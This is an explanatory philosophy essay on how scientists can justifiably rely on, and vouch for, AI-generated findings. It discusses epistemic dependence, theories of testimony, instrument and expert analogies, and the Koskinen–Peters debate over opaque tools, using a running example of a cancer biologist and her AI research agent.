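# Who vouches for AI-generated scientific findings, and how far to rely on them

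## Why scientists rely on results they have not checked

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, data analyses and scientific hypotheses. Researchers often cannot check all of this material, but they still have to decide what to do with it. The general problem is how a person can rationally accept a claim based on someone else's work. Philosophers were writing about this problem, with human colleagues in mind, long before AI could do research.

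A cancer biologist might give an AI research agent (a system that carries out research tasks with little step-by-step direction) gene-activity data from 2,000 tumours. The agent reports that high activity in one gene predicts resistance to a common drug, and it supplies several thousand lines of code. The biologist knows tumours well but doesn't know the statistical methods the agent chose, and a specialist would need months to audit them. She has to decide whether to base her next experiment on the finding and whether to put her name to a paper that reports it.

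Her position is common among scientists. The National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) describes scientists as largely laypeople outside their own specialties. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for a belief when one does not have the evidence for it or could not assess it.

### Hardwig's argument

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gave the problem its best-known form. It argues that person B can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons, based on evidence, to believe it. This holds even if B has not done the research, could never do it, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. If we deny this, we have to call a large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational and accept the strange conclusion that people become less rational as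 their society learns more.

B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A and not the claim itself. Finding out about A's evidence gives B no stronger a case for the claim than there already was. B may also rely on C, who relies on A, but Hardwig insisted that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence. That requirement is hard to meet when an AI system did the work, because the biologist could follow her chain to its end and find no person there who had examined the analysis.

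Hardwig's main example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, told him how the team had produced it. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The experimenters then split into five regional groups to analyze the data. They searched more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles, which are short-lived. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

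Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. The few who wrote the draft did not understand everything in it either; they prepared a text for the others to correct and argue over. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

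Hardwig considered three possible answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports. The first is that nobody does, which he found unattractive because it would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge. The second is that an individual can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The third is that only the community knows it, so a physicist on the team may say "we know" but not "I know". In 1985 he left the choice between the last two to the reader.

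Hardwig returned to the matter in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), where he defended vicarious knowledge. According to Rolin in *Trust in Science*, Hardwig's argument there relied on what he called the principle of testimony. If A has grounds for thinking that B (now the source) has good reasons for a claim, those are also grounds for A to accept the claim. Whether A's belief is reliable therefore depends on B's character. B has to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of B's own knowledge.

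Although scientists know that fraud ends careers, Hardwig thought that institutional reforms could reduce the need for good character but never remove it, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". In support, Rolin cites the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, who points out that peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, and that universities and editors are often in no position to punish a cheat.

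Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, whose replies Miller and Freiman review in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, hold that a hearer need not trust blindly because indirect evidence is normally plentiful. Several people may confirm the same report, the speaker may show signs of sincerity and competence, and experts have track records of successful or failed predictions. On this view, Hardwig's dilemma does not arise.

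Boaz Miller answers these critics by comparing two situations. In one, a scientist believes a colleague whose evidence is sound. In the other, the colleague's evidence is defective, but everything the scientist can observe about the colleague is the same. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case, so the colleague's evidence must make the difference. This seems right about knowledge, but it is a weaker objection to the critics' view of what to believe, because the scientist is equally reasonable in both situations and has only the indirect evidence to go on. The biologist is in the same position. She can use whatever she learns about how the agent performed on similar data for which somebody already knew the answer.

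### Two theories of testimony

In philosophy, testimony means coming to believe something because someone says it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two standard theories of when such a belief is justified.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, such as learning that the speaker has been wrong about this subject before. Reductionists also require that there be no defeaters, but they don't think that is enough.

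Suppose a chemist receives a message from a doctoral student she has never heard of, at a university she knows nothing about, saying that a certain compound breaks down at 140 degrees Celsius. Nothing in the message looks wrong or conflicts with what she knows. An anti-reductionist would allow her to believe it, while a reductionist would tell her to wait until she has some reason to think the student reliable. A description of the method that shows competence could be enough. If a standard handbook gave 210 degrees, she would have a defeater, and on both theories she should not simply take the student's word.

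Reductionists and anti-reductionists each have an example that the other side struggles to explain. Reductionists ask whether we may believe an anonymous blogger merely because we have no reason for doubt. Anti-reductionists point to a traveller in a foreign city who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Anti-reductionists add that checking whether people are generally reliable would mean relying on still more people.

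The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among the anti-reductionists, but his formula requires the hearer to have good reasons concerning the speaker, which sounds closer to reductionism. The dispute may matter less in laboratories than in theory. Rolin describes field research by Susann Wagenknecht, who found that scientists rarely believe a collaborator on trust alone. They ask questions, compare the answers with what they already know, and end up with a partial grasp of the evidence and reasons to think the person trustworthy.

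Both theories were developed for human speakers, and extending them to software is not straightforward. DuVall (2026) applies them to language models in a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, and argues that the models are not credible as ordinary testifiers on either theory, though they can count as credible experts in limited circumstances.

### Trust, mere reliance and opacity

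Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance, although people speak of trusting both colleagues and thermometers. To trust someone is to expect them to honour a commitment, while merely relying on something is only expecting it to work. Annette Baier distinguished the two by how we react to failure. Trusting, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust). For example, a colleague who invents temperature readings betrays us, whereas a broken thermometer only disappoints us.

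Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that it is a commitment by the trusted person. In her example, colleagues might come to rely on the leftovers of someone who always brings too much lunch to work. That person never committed to feeding them, so packing less would not wrong them.

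Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, uses the same distinction to reject Hardwig's conclusion, though he draws the line in a different place. He says that trusting a scientist means assuming that the scientist has good reasons for a report, while relying on a scientist means assuming only that the scientist can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. He compares this with baseball, where even Ty Cobb, who holds the record career batting average of .366, failed far more often than he succeeded. A manager picks such a player without assuming that he will get a hit. Machery concludes that scientists can work together in the same way, treating a colleague's report as something that might be true.

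This describes well how a careful person might use an uncertain result, but it fits the biologist's choice of experiment better than her choice about the paper. She can sensibly test a finding that she thinks may be right. If she asserts it in print, her readers will assume that she has good reasons for it, not just that she thinks it might be true.

Opacity makes either attitude harder to justify. A process is epistemically opaque to people who cannot follow the steps by which it reaches its result. Wagenknecht, as Rolin explains, makes a related distinction between opaque and translucent dependence. My dependence on you is opaque if I lack the expertise to gather and analyse your evidence myself. It is translucent if I have the expertise but took no part in the work because we divided the labour. The biologist's dependence on the agent's code is opaque, while that of a statistician who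 could read the code but has not is translucent. How the agent chose that gene and that method may be opaque to everyone.

### Belief and accountability

The biologist's decisions raise two easily confused questions: whether she is justified in believing the finding, and who is accountable if it is wrong. If she signs the paper, she vouches for the finding, meaning she publicly stands behind it so that others may rely on it and hold her accountable. Being accountable means having to explain the work, correct it and, if necessary, bear sanctions for it.

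A scientist can be justified in believing a result even when it is unclear who is accountable for it. A theorist who used the measurement in Hardwig's example had good grounds for doing so, because a large and experienced team had produced it and a respected journal had published it. But if someone in one of the five groups had made a mistake that spoiled the number, it would have been unclear which of the 99 authors owed the theorist an explanation. Miller and Freiman note that the lead author traditionally took responsibility for a paper, and that this works less well when colleagues make vital contributions outside the lead author's expertise. In some commercial drug research, it has become impossible to identify anyone who could take responsibility for a trial's results.

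The reverse also happens. Machery quotes a senior scientist who had been promoting an apparently groundbreaking result from her laboratory when she discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had made up the data. She felt humiliated and thought she deserved it, because she had stopped reviewing his original data once the exciting early results came in. She almost certainly had to answer for what her laboratory claimed, but it is much harder to say whether she had been justified in believing him. She had looked at his data at the start and had no known reason to suspect him, but she had also stopped doing the check most likely to catch him.

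Journals do not accept an AI system as an author, so a paper reporting AI-generated work will have a person's name on it. Readers therefore know whom to ask about the finding, but the person's signature adds no evidence for it.

### What can be checked in an AI-generated finding

People can sometimes check a result even when the process that produced it is opaque. How far they can check it depends on whether it is a formal proof, a prediction or an interpretation.

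A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a proof assistant, such as the program Lean, to test whether each step follows from the ones before. People can run that test without understanding how the AI found the argument, but they must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

AI-generated findings should be compared with ordinary mathematics, which is less certain than its reputation suggests. Greiffenhagen repeats an editor's remark, made partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, and also cites a 1935 count of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Mathematicians also build on proofs they have not checked. The Diversity Reading List's *epistemic dependence* summarises an argument by Andersen and colleagues that a mathematician protects her own work by waiting until several experts have checked a proof before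 she relies on it.

Scientists can test an AI system's prediction without examining the reasoning behind it. If the system predicts that a new compound will block a certain enzyme, a laboratory can make the compound and see whether it does. But someone has to pay for the test before knowing the result. Scientists already leave many results from human research unrepeated. Rolin notes that checking everything would be expensive and would delay other research, and that scientists get more credit for new findings than for replications.

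Interpretations of data or of a body of literature are the hardest to check. An AI system might read 300 papers on a chemical and conclude that it is harmful. A researcher can confirm that the papers exist and contain the results the system attributes to them. But the conclusion also depends on how much weight the system gives each kind of study. Miller and Freiman point out that scientists may give epidemiological studies more weight than toxicology when they judge whether a substance is harmful. These choices depend partly on whether missing a real danger seems worse than raising a false alarm. Anyone who accepts the conclusion unchecked also accepts those choices, perhaps without knowing what they were.

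One report can contain different kinds of findings. The biologist's agent predicts that patients whose tumours show high activity in the gene will respond badly to the drug, and she can test that on a new group of patients. If the agent also concludes that the gene causes the resistance, a successful prediction would not establish that, because the gene might only be active alongside the real cause.

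## Is an AI system a witness, an instrument or something else?

Suppose the biologist's agent wrote in its report: "Of the 240 tumours with high activity in the gene, 156 did not respond to the drug, compared with 528 of the other 1,760." Those are non-response rates of 65 percent and 30 percent. Whether she can reasonably believe the figures, and what should make her doubt them, depends partly on what kind of source she takes the agent to be.

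If a colleague had given her the figures, she could believe them because the colleague is honest and knows how to handle such data. A financial interest in the result would be a reason for doubt. If a counting machine had produced them, honesty would be irrelevant. She would want to know whether anyone had tested the machine on samples with a known composition, and whether her own samples were similar. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) calls this the difference between an informant and a mere source, a distinction it takes from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. We can challenge an informant and accept corrections. A thermometer is a mere source, so we check its calibration rather than argue with its readings.

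People argue with chatbots and accept their corrections, as they do with informants. That alone does not make a chatbot an informant, because people can be wrong about what they are dealing with.

### The case against AI testimony

The usual view in philosophy is that AI systems cannot testify. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, sets out the standard argument. To testify to a claim, a source must believe it, intend to testify to it and be a responsible agent. Conversational AI systems do not meet these conditions, so we can learn from them at most as we learn from a thermometer.

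Requiring an intention also excludes some simpler machines. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic train announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making a statement when nobody is making one. But she doesn't think passengers should ignore them. A passenger who learns that the voice is automatic has the same grounds as before for believing that the train leaves at noon.

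The demand for responsibility is central to what philosophers call the assurance view. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that telling someone something gives them a reason for belief that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A colleague who sees a technician hurrying to empty a laboratory freezer can infer that it has failed, whether or not the technician wants her to know. If the technician tells her that it has failed, she also has the technician's assurance. The technician has freely taken responsibility for the claim, so she can blame the technician if it is false and send anyone who questions her about it to the technician.

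On this view, the agent gives the biologist no assurance about the 240 tumours. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that we can testify only if we "stand behind our words", and that machines cannot, because we cannot hold them responsible for what they do. It is hard to see who else could give that assurance. The developer has never seen the sentence and knows nothing about the tumours. Freiman quotes Sanford Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. Even blaming the programmer seems strained when the agent chose its own statistical method.

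If Moran is right, the biologist cannot take the agent's word for the figures, but she may have other grounds for believing them. He separates whether an assurance gives a hearer a reason from whether that reason is any good, which depends on the background conditions. A technician who can't read the freezer's display gives a poor assurance, while someone who has been given no assurance may have excellent evidence.

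### Learning from words

In Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, we learn from people's words, not from their beliefs. On the traditional picture, a speaker passes on knowledge she already has, so she must first have the right belief. The blog *sotto voce* retells Lackey's example of Bertha, whose brain injury has produced a precise mismatch between what she believes and what she says. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer. A walker can learn from her that there is a deer nearby, even though Bertha does not know it herself.

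If reliable statements are enough for Bertha's hearers, they may be enough for the agent's users. It would matter whether the agent tends to produce true sentences about datasets, and whether it would have given a different number if the data had been different, but not whether it believes anything about the tumours.

Lackey's definition of testimony also seems to leave room for this. In the version Freiman quotes, a speaker testifies through an act of communication if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if it is reasonable to take it as conveying that information. So a hearer's reasonable interpretation can be enough. Lackey mentions Sylvia Plath's diaries, which appeared after her death and can inform readers although she may never have meant anyone to read them.

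Lackey does not extend the account to machines. She says that we acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals. Anyone who uses her account to defend AI testimony has to keep her explanation of how words can give us knowledge but drop her restriction to persons. This seems defensible, because the walker's knowledge of the deer does not appear to depend on Bertha's desires or goals. But Lackey also requires hearers to have some positive reasons of their own, so the biologist can't just assume that the agent is as reliable as Bertha.

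Moran and Lackey could both be right about the agent's sentence. Nobody has guaranteed the figures to the biologist, and she has nobody to refer a sceptical reviewer to. If the agent is reliable with this sort of data and she has evidence that it is, she may still know that 156 of the 240 tumours did not respond.

Other sentences in the report may have a human origin. If the agent writes that earlier studies linked the gene to drug resistance, it is drawing on papers that people wrote and signed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of human testimony from its training text without gaining the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source or the reasons to doubt a claim. If so, a model might repeat a well-known study's conclusion without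 mentioning that the journal later retracted the study.

### Calibration and theory

If the agent is not a witness, the obvious alternative is an instrument. We trust a thermometer's readings because someone has calibrated it against known temperatures and because we have a theory of why mercury expands as it warms. Nobody has to assert the reading for us to be justified in believing it.

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks whether this explains our reliance on deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. In deep learning, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights in a large network to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on the resulting models, but he argues that the justification is not of a familiar type.

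Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas under high voltage, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a detectable charge. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before anyone knew of pH. They had good reason to think something in the world was causing the result and would cause it again under the same conditions. The machine that measured gene activity in the biologist's tumours is an instrument of this kind. A trained network also runs on physical hardware, but Duede points out that no direct causal process connects the world to its answer. The network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs.

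Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for instance, finds approximate solutions to equations that can't be solved exactly. Nobody checks every step, but scientists know which mathematical methods the program uses and when those methods work. In principle, they could do the whole calculation by hand. Scientists can also see all the arithmetic in a trained network, but they don't know what general rule the network follows, if any, so they can't say when that rule would fail.

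Duede argues that a good track record does not solve this problem. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data. Several models may score equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. Events that are rare in the test data may also be fairly common in the world.

Duede also considers whether we could rely on a network as we rely on an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it has a good reputation. Following Hardwig, Duede holds that such reliance must ultimately rest on evidence, in this case a proof that other experts can examine. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in the same way. Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new type of justification and suggests that experiments on the models themselves might help provide it.

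Duede was writing in 2022, mainly about models that classify and predict, and his low opinion of methods for explaining their behaviour dates from then. The biologist's agent, by contrast, writes code. The figure of 156 out of 240 comes from an ordinary program, which a statistician can read and anyone with the data can run again, so the instrument view fits that part of the work well. But the agent also decided which tumours to leave out, what level of activity to call "high" and which of several thousand genes to report. Duede's argument still applies to those decisions. The agent may explain them in plain English, and an expert can judge whether the explanation makes sense, but that explanation might not describe what actually produced them.

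The meaning of "instrument" may be changing. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes scientific instruments that learn from data how to convert signals into measurements, whereas older ones used a fixed formula with a physical basis. Users of such an instrument need to ask what data it learned from, as well as whether it has been calibrated.

### Burge and computer proof

Philosophers had already argued about whether computers used in mathematics are like laboratory equipment. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, so no person could go through the whole proof.

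Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe the debate that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that our knowledge of the theorem depends on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Since we can learn this only from experience, he thought the theorem was empirical knowledge, like the result of an experiment.

Tyler Burge disagreed. His view relies on a distinction between two ways of having good grounds for a belief, as a review of his book *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. A person has a justification if she can cite good reasons for the belief. She has an entitlement if the belief is well grounded even though she may not be able to cite reasons for it.

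Burge compared relying on a computer to relying on memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She does not test her memory first, and the published proof does not include the premise that her memory is reliable. Burge held that she is entitled to rely on it unless she has reason for doubt. He thought Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on their computer in the same way, because it was doing their own reasoning faster. At any moment they could, in principle, have said which case it was checking and how. They did not first need evidence that the computer was working, though they would have lost the entitlement if they had learned that it was malfunctioning. Burge considered a thermometer different, because someone who trusts it is going beyond reasoning.

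Burge also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius had a strong enough record, we would have grounds for believing what they told us, but not the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey place neural networks in the same position. They imagine a network that has never made a mistake about whether a case can be coloured with four colours, and that gives a positive answer for all 1,834. Mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but, Duede and Davey argue, not mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say how the network had assessed any of the cases. Mathematicians could avoid this problem if the network also wrote a formal proof for a proof assistant to check, provided they understood how the proof assistant worked.

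Burge's distinction is also useful for the tumour data, although the biologist's finding is empirical. Someone who understands the agent's code can let the computer do the counting without first proving that it counts correctly. The biologist would have to ask a statistician, and so rely on ordinary human testimony. Neither of them is similarly entitled to accept the agent's choice of tumours without examining it themselves or having evidence that the agent usually chooses well.

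### Expert-like sources

When the agent decides which tumours to exclude, it does a job the biologist would normally give an expert. Some philosophers therefore want a concept for sources that fill an expert's role without having an expert's beliefs or intentions. Bell (2026) calls them "pseudoexperts" in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*.

Rico Hauswald prefers to count AI systems as epistemic authorities. An epistemic authority is normally a person who knows more than we do about some subject and can tell us about it, which excludes anything without beliefs. Bell explains that Hauswald changes the definition to include any source that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough for us to adopt the attitude it suggests. Bell objects that tree rings would then be an authority on a tree's age. The objection seems right, because people consult experts partly to get answers to new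 questions, which tree rings can't provide.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, raises a different objection, that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. This is a better reason for not letting a model vouch for a finding than for denying that its answers can be worth believing.

Some philosophers take positions in between. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, attribute expertise to a person and an AI system together, not to the system alone. DuVall judges language models against eleven criteria for credible expertise and warns that the models do not justify the immediate trust many laypeople place in them.

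Freiman has proposed two new terms. "Technology-based beliefs" are beliefs we get from machines that use natural language. They resemble beliefs from testimony because they come to us in sentences, and beliefs from instruments because their source is not human. "AI-testimony" is a statement that an AI system generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that we experience much like a statement from a person. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for such statements, but leaves open how they should share that responsibility.

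Bell doubts that new definitions help much. In Bell's example, a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of the results. The professor realizes that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition. Researchers do something similar if they run an agent ten times and report the most interesting result. A definition that excludes such cases would leave out a common use of AI. Readers also have a particular reason to doubt a result selected this way if they aren't told about the other nine runs.

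Bell suggests that we instead treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers when we answer questions about them, except where a difference between the two affects the answer. Suppose the biologist has two agents that disagree about the gene. If they were human experts, she would compare their track records, look for bias and find out whether other experts agreed with either of them. Bell thinks she can do much the same with the agents, looking for gaps in the training data in place of some human biases. This is sensible advice, but she should treat agreement among agents with more care. Five agents that share an underlying model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement could be little better evidence than one agent's answer.

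*AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The biologist's agent supports this view, since its code is best judged as an instrument and its choice of what to analyse as the work of an expert-like source. The witness view fits least well, except in Lackey's version, which requires much the same evidence of reliability as the expert-like view. The table shows what follows from each view.

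| View of the AI system | What licenses belief | What defeats it | Who, if anyone, vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | For Moran, a speaker's free assurance under the right background conditions. For Lackey, reliable statements and some positive reasons on the hearer's side. | Signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent, or that statements of this sort are often false. | For Moran, the speaker must, and an AI system cannot. On the reply built on Lackey's account, nobody has to. |
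| Instrument | Calibration, together with good reason to rely on the physical process or the procedure. | A malfunction, use outside the tested conditions, or a method that does not suit the data. | The instrument does not. Its makers and users answer for how they build and use it. |
| Expert-like source | A good record on similar questions, agreement among independent sources, and reasons or code that others can examine. | Errors on similar tasks, gaps in the training data, tampering, or selective reporting of runs. | The system does not. A person who adopts the finding and publishes it does. |

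## Can a researcher vouch for a tool nobody can inspect?

If an AI system cannot vouch for its findings, a person has to. Scientists already vouch for results from instruments they don't understand, which seems acceptable as long as somebody else understands the instrument and can answer for it. But nobody understands many AI systems well enough to do this, and even the developers often cannot say why a system produced a particular output. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this leaves a gap in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another.

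### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen starts from a view that she says most philosophers in the field accept. She calls it the necessary trust view, and it goes back to Hardwig. On this view, scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, not merely rely on them. That means trusting them not to invent data, work carelessly or steal ideas. Scientific communities limit the risk through training, peer review and records that let other experts check the work later.

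This account also covers instruments, because people design and build them. When we cross a bridge, we trust its engineers and builders rather than the bridge itself. Similarly, a geneticist who does not understand her sequencing machine can trust the people who designed it.

AI systems disrupt this arrangement because many of them have what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if they are by nature unable to know everything relevant about how it reaches its results. With ordinary opacity, a person who doesn't know how a process works can learn. Humphreys wrote in 2009 that computer simulations were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen thinks the same is true of many systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers.

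Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who work together depend on work they cannot check, so they must trust one another.
2. Trust in a scientist is rationally grounded only if that scientist can take informed responsibility for the work, including any value judgements in it.
3. Nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices made inside an essentially opaque tool.
4. Scientists now use essentially opaque tools to justify their findings.

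If all four are true, the necessary trust view cannot account for science that relies on these tools. Koskinen complains that philosophers who defend AI-based science tend to ignore the arguments for trust, which she considers too strong to set aside. She does not conclude that the findings are false or that scientists should stop using AI, and she has no objection when a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means.

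Classification, which often involves value judgements, is the easiest way to understand the second and third premises. Suppose a team wants to know whether a pesticide harms the liver and has 50,000 images of tissue to sort into "healthy" and "damaged". Many of the images are borderline, so whoever sorts them has to decide whether it is worse to miss real harm or to raise a false alarm. If a pathologist does it, her colleagues can ask what she counted as damage and why she sorted a particular image as she did, and they may decide that her standard was too strict.

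If the team trains a neural network to sort the images, nobody writes the standard down. The team can choose how high a score an image needs to count as damaged, but it cannot say exactly what in the tissue produces the score. Two similar borderline images might get different scores for a good reason or a bad one. On Koskinen's view, a team member who signs the paper would take responsibility for choices that neither she nor anyone she could ask can explain.

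One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the network as a single "extended" agent. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and that the person need not monitor it because we don't monitor our own memory. Koskinen replies that science has stricter standards for memory than everyday life does. Historians, for example, do not accept people's recollections as evidence without question.

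Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard also allow extended agents, but only if the person can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque classifiers can do this. She describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible.

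### Peters's objections

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) points out that much of the AI in science is not opaque. Scientists can fully explain a linear regression or a decision tree, and these simpler models often perform as well as neural networks when the data consist of a few meaningful, well-organised variables. The premise that scientists now depend on opaque tools is therefore only partly true. A team that can use a transparent model without losing accuracy probably should. But images of tissue don't consist of such variables, and neither does the mixture of text and code that an AI research agent works with.

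Peters's main objection is to the premise that nobody can take informed responsibility for an opaque tool. He says that taking responsibility might require fully understanding how the tool works internally, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks the weaker requirement is enough for trust, and that the developers and operators of opaque systems can meet it.

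He gives the example of a parent who doesn't fully understand why their three-year-old son acts as he does. The boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI system, yet the parent is still responsible if he damages someone's property. This shows that people can be responsible for something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for what it tells them. If the boy says the dog broke a neighbour's window, the parent may pay for the window but may not know whether he is right.

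Peters's argument about human opacity is stronger. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking, as Koskinen herself accepts, and the reasons they sincerely give for a conclusion may not be what led them to it. If we could trust people only when someone understood everything that produced their conclusions, we could not trust any scientist. Peters takes this to show that the second premise is false if "informed responsibility" means full understanding. He thinks we trust scientists because of outside checks, such as training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce their results, and that we can apply similar checks to AI.

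Koskinen published a rejoinder later in 2024, and Peters (2024) quotes its main points in his reply, *Living with Uncertainty*. She requires scientists to be able to give other scientists what they need to evaluate a conclusion, but not to know everything that goes on in their own heads. For classification, someone must be able "to describe, upon request, the basis of the classifications used" and to explain individual decisions. Koskinen calls these justificatory reasons and denies that current methods for explaining AI outputs provide them. She also separates moral and legal responsibility from informed epistemic responsibility, which is the ability to answer for a result as a piece of knowledge. Developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without having this ability.

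With her reply, the second premise no longer requires full understanding, so it survives the objection about human minds. The dispute then returns to the third premise and to whether anyone can give suitable reasons for an opaque tool's output.

Peters thinks a researcher can vouch for a tool nobody can inspect. He imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques, protein deposits associated with the disease, and says she has trained on thousands of scans and been highly accurate so far. Those are good reasons, even though they don't describe everything that happened in her brain. Developers can offer similar reasons for a neural network's output. A method called SHAP estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, which can reveal, for example, whether a patient's race unduly affected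 a classification. Developers can check the estimate by masking the features it identifies and seeing whether the network's performance drops.

The comparison works well for some networks. Doctors already know that plaques are a sign of Alzheimer's, so they can judge the radiologist's diagnosis without knowing how she reached it. If SHAP shows that a network also responded to the plaques, they can judge its answer in the same way. But SHAP might instead highlight a patch of tissue in which no doctor sees anything unusual. The doctors would know which part of the image mattered, but not why it should count as evidence of the disease, so they would have to rely on the network's track record. This is an awkward limit on Peters's reply, since scientists often use AI precisely to find patterns that people have missed.

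In addition to a good record, Peters wants developers to validate their systems with relevant experts, monitor them, work with the scientists who will use them, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the systems do. He admits that current explanation methods may still fall well short of this. Until they improve, he suggests, a researcher could take more responsibility for one AI-generated result than for another, because trust and epistemic responsibility come in degrees. This fits how scientists already write about their findings. A team might assert that a pesticide damages the liver, or report only that a classifier found more images of damaged tissue in the exposed group.

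### Reliability without inspection

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that opaque AI poses no new problem for social epistemology. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. He holds that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have established, by experiment or observation, that it is reliable in the context where the scientists want to use it. In his view, they don't need to trust anyone to understand its inner workings.

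This keeps Koskinen's first premise, because scientists still have to trust the people who did the testing, but it changes what anyone has to take responsibility for. A researcher who evaluated AlphaFold2 can explain which proteins she used, how she measured the errors and what she left out, since none of that is opaque. If Ortmann is right, the second premise is too strong because it requires responsibility for every choice within the work, including choices inside the tool.

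Computational reliabilism gives a fuller account of what can justify belief in an opaque system's results. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations. It builds on process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so they look for indicators of reliability that people can examine.

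Programmers can verify that the code solves the intended equations correctly, and scientists can validate the results against observations. They can also vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold up, which is called robustness analysis. Other evidence comes from the tool's past successes and failures and from the judgement of experts in the field. All of this evidence has to be reliable. If scientists validated a climate model against faulty temperature records, a close match would be no reason to believe its forecasts.

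Suppose the liver team gives 1,000 of its images to three experienced pathologists, who agree on how to classify them. The network agrees with the pathologists on 960. In 30 of the other 40, it classified damaged tissue as healthy. The network misses damage more often than it raises false alarms, which tells the team something about the value judgement that worried Koskinen. The team can lower the score an image needs to count as damaged, or keep the current score and defend that choice in the paper. The pathologists can explain the standard behind their own classifications. Nobody understands the network any better, but the team can take informed responsibility for how it uses the results.

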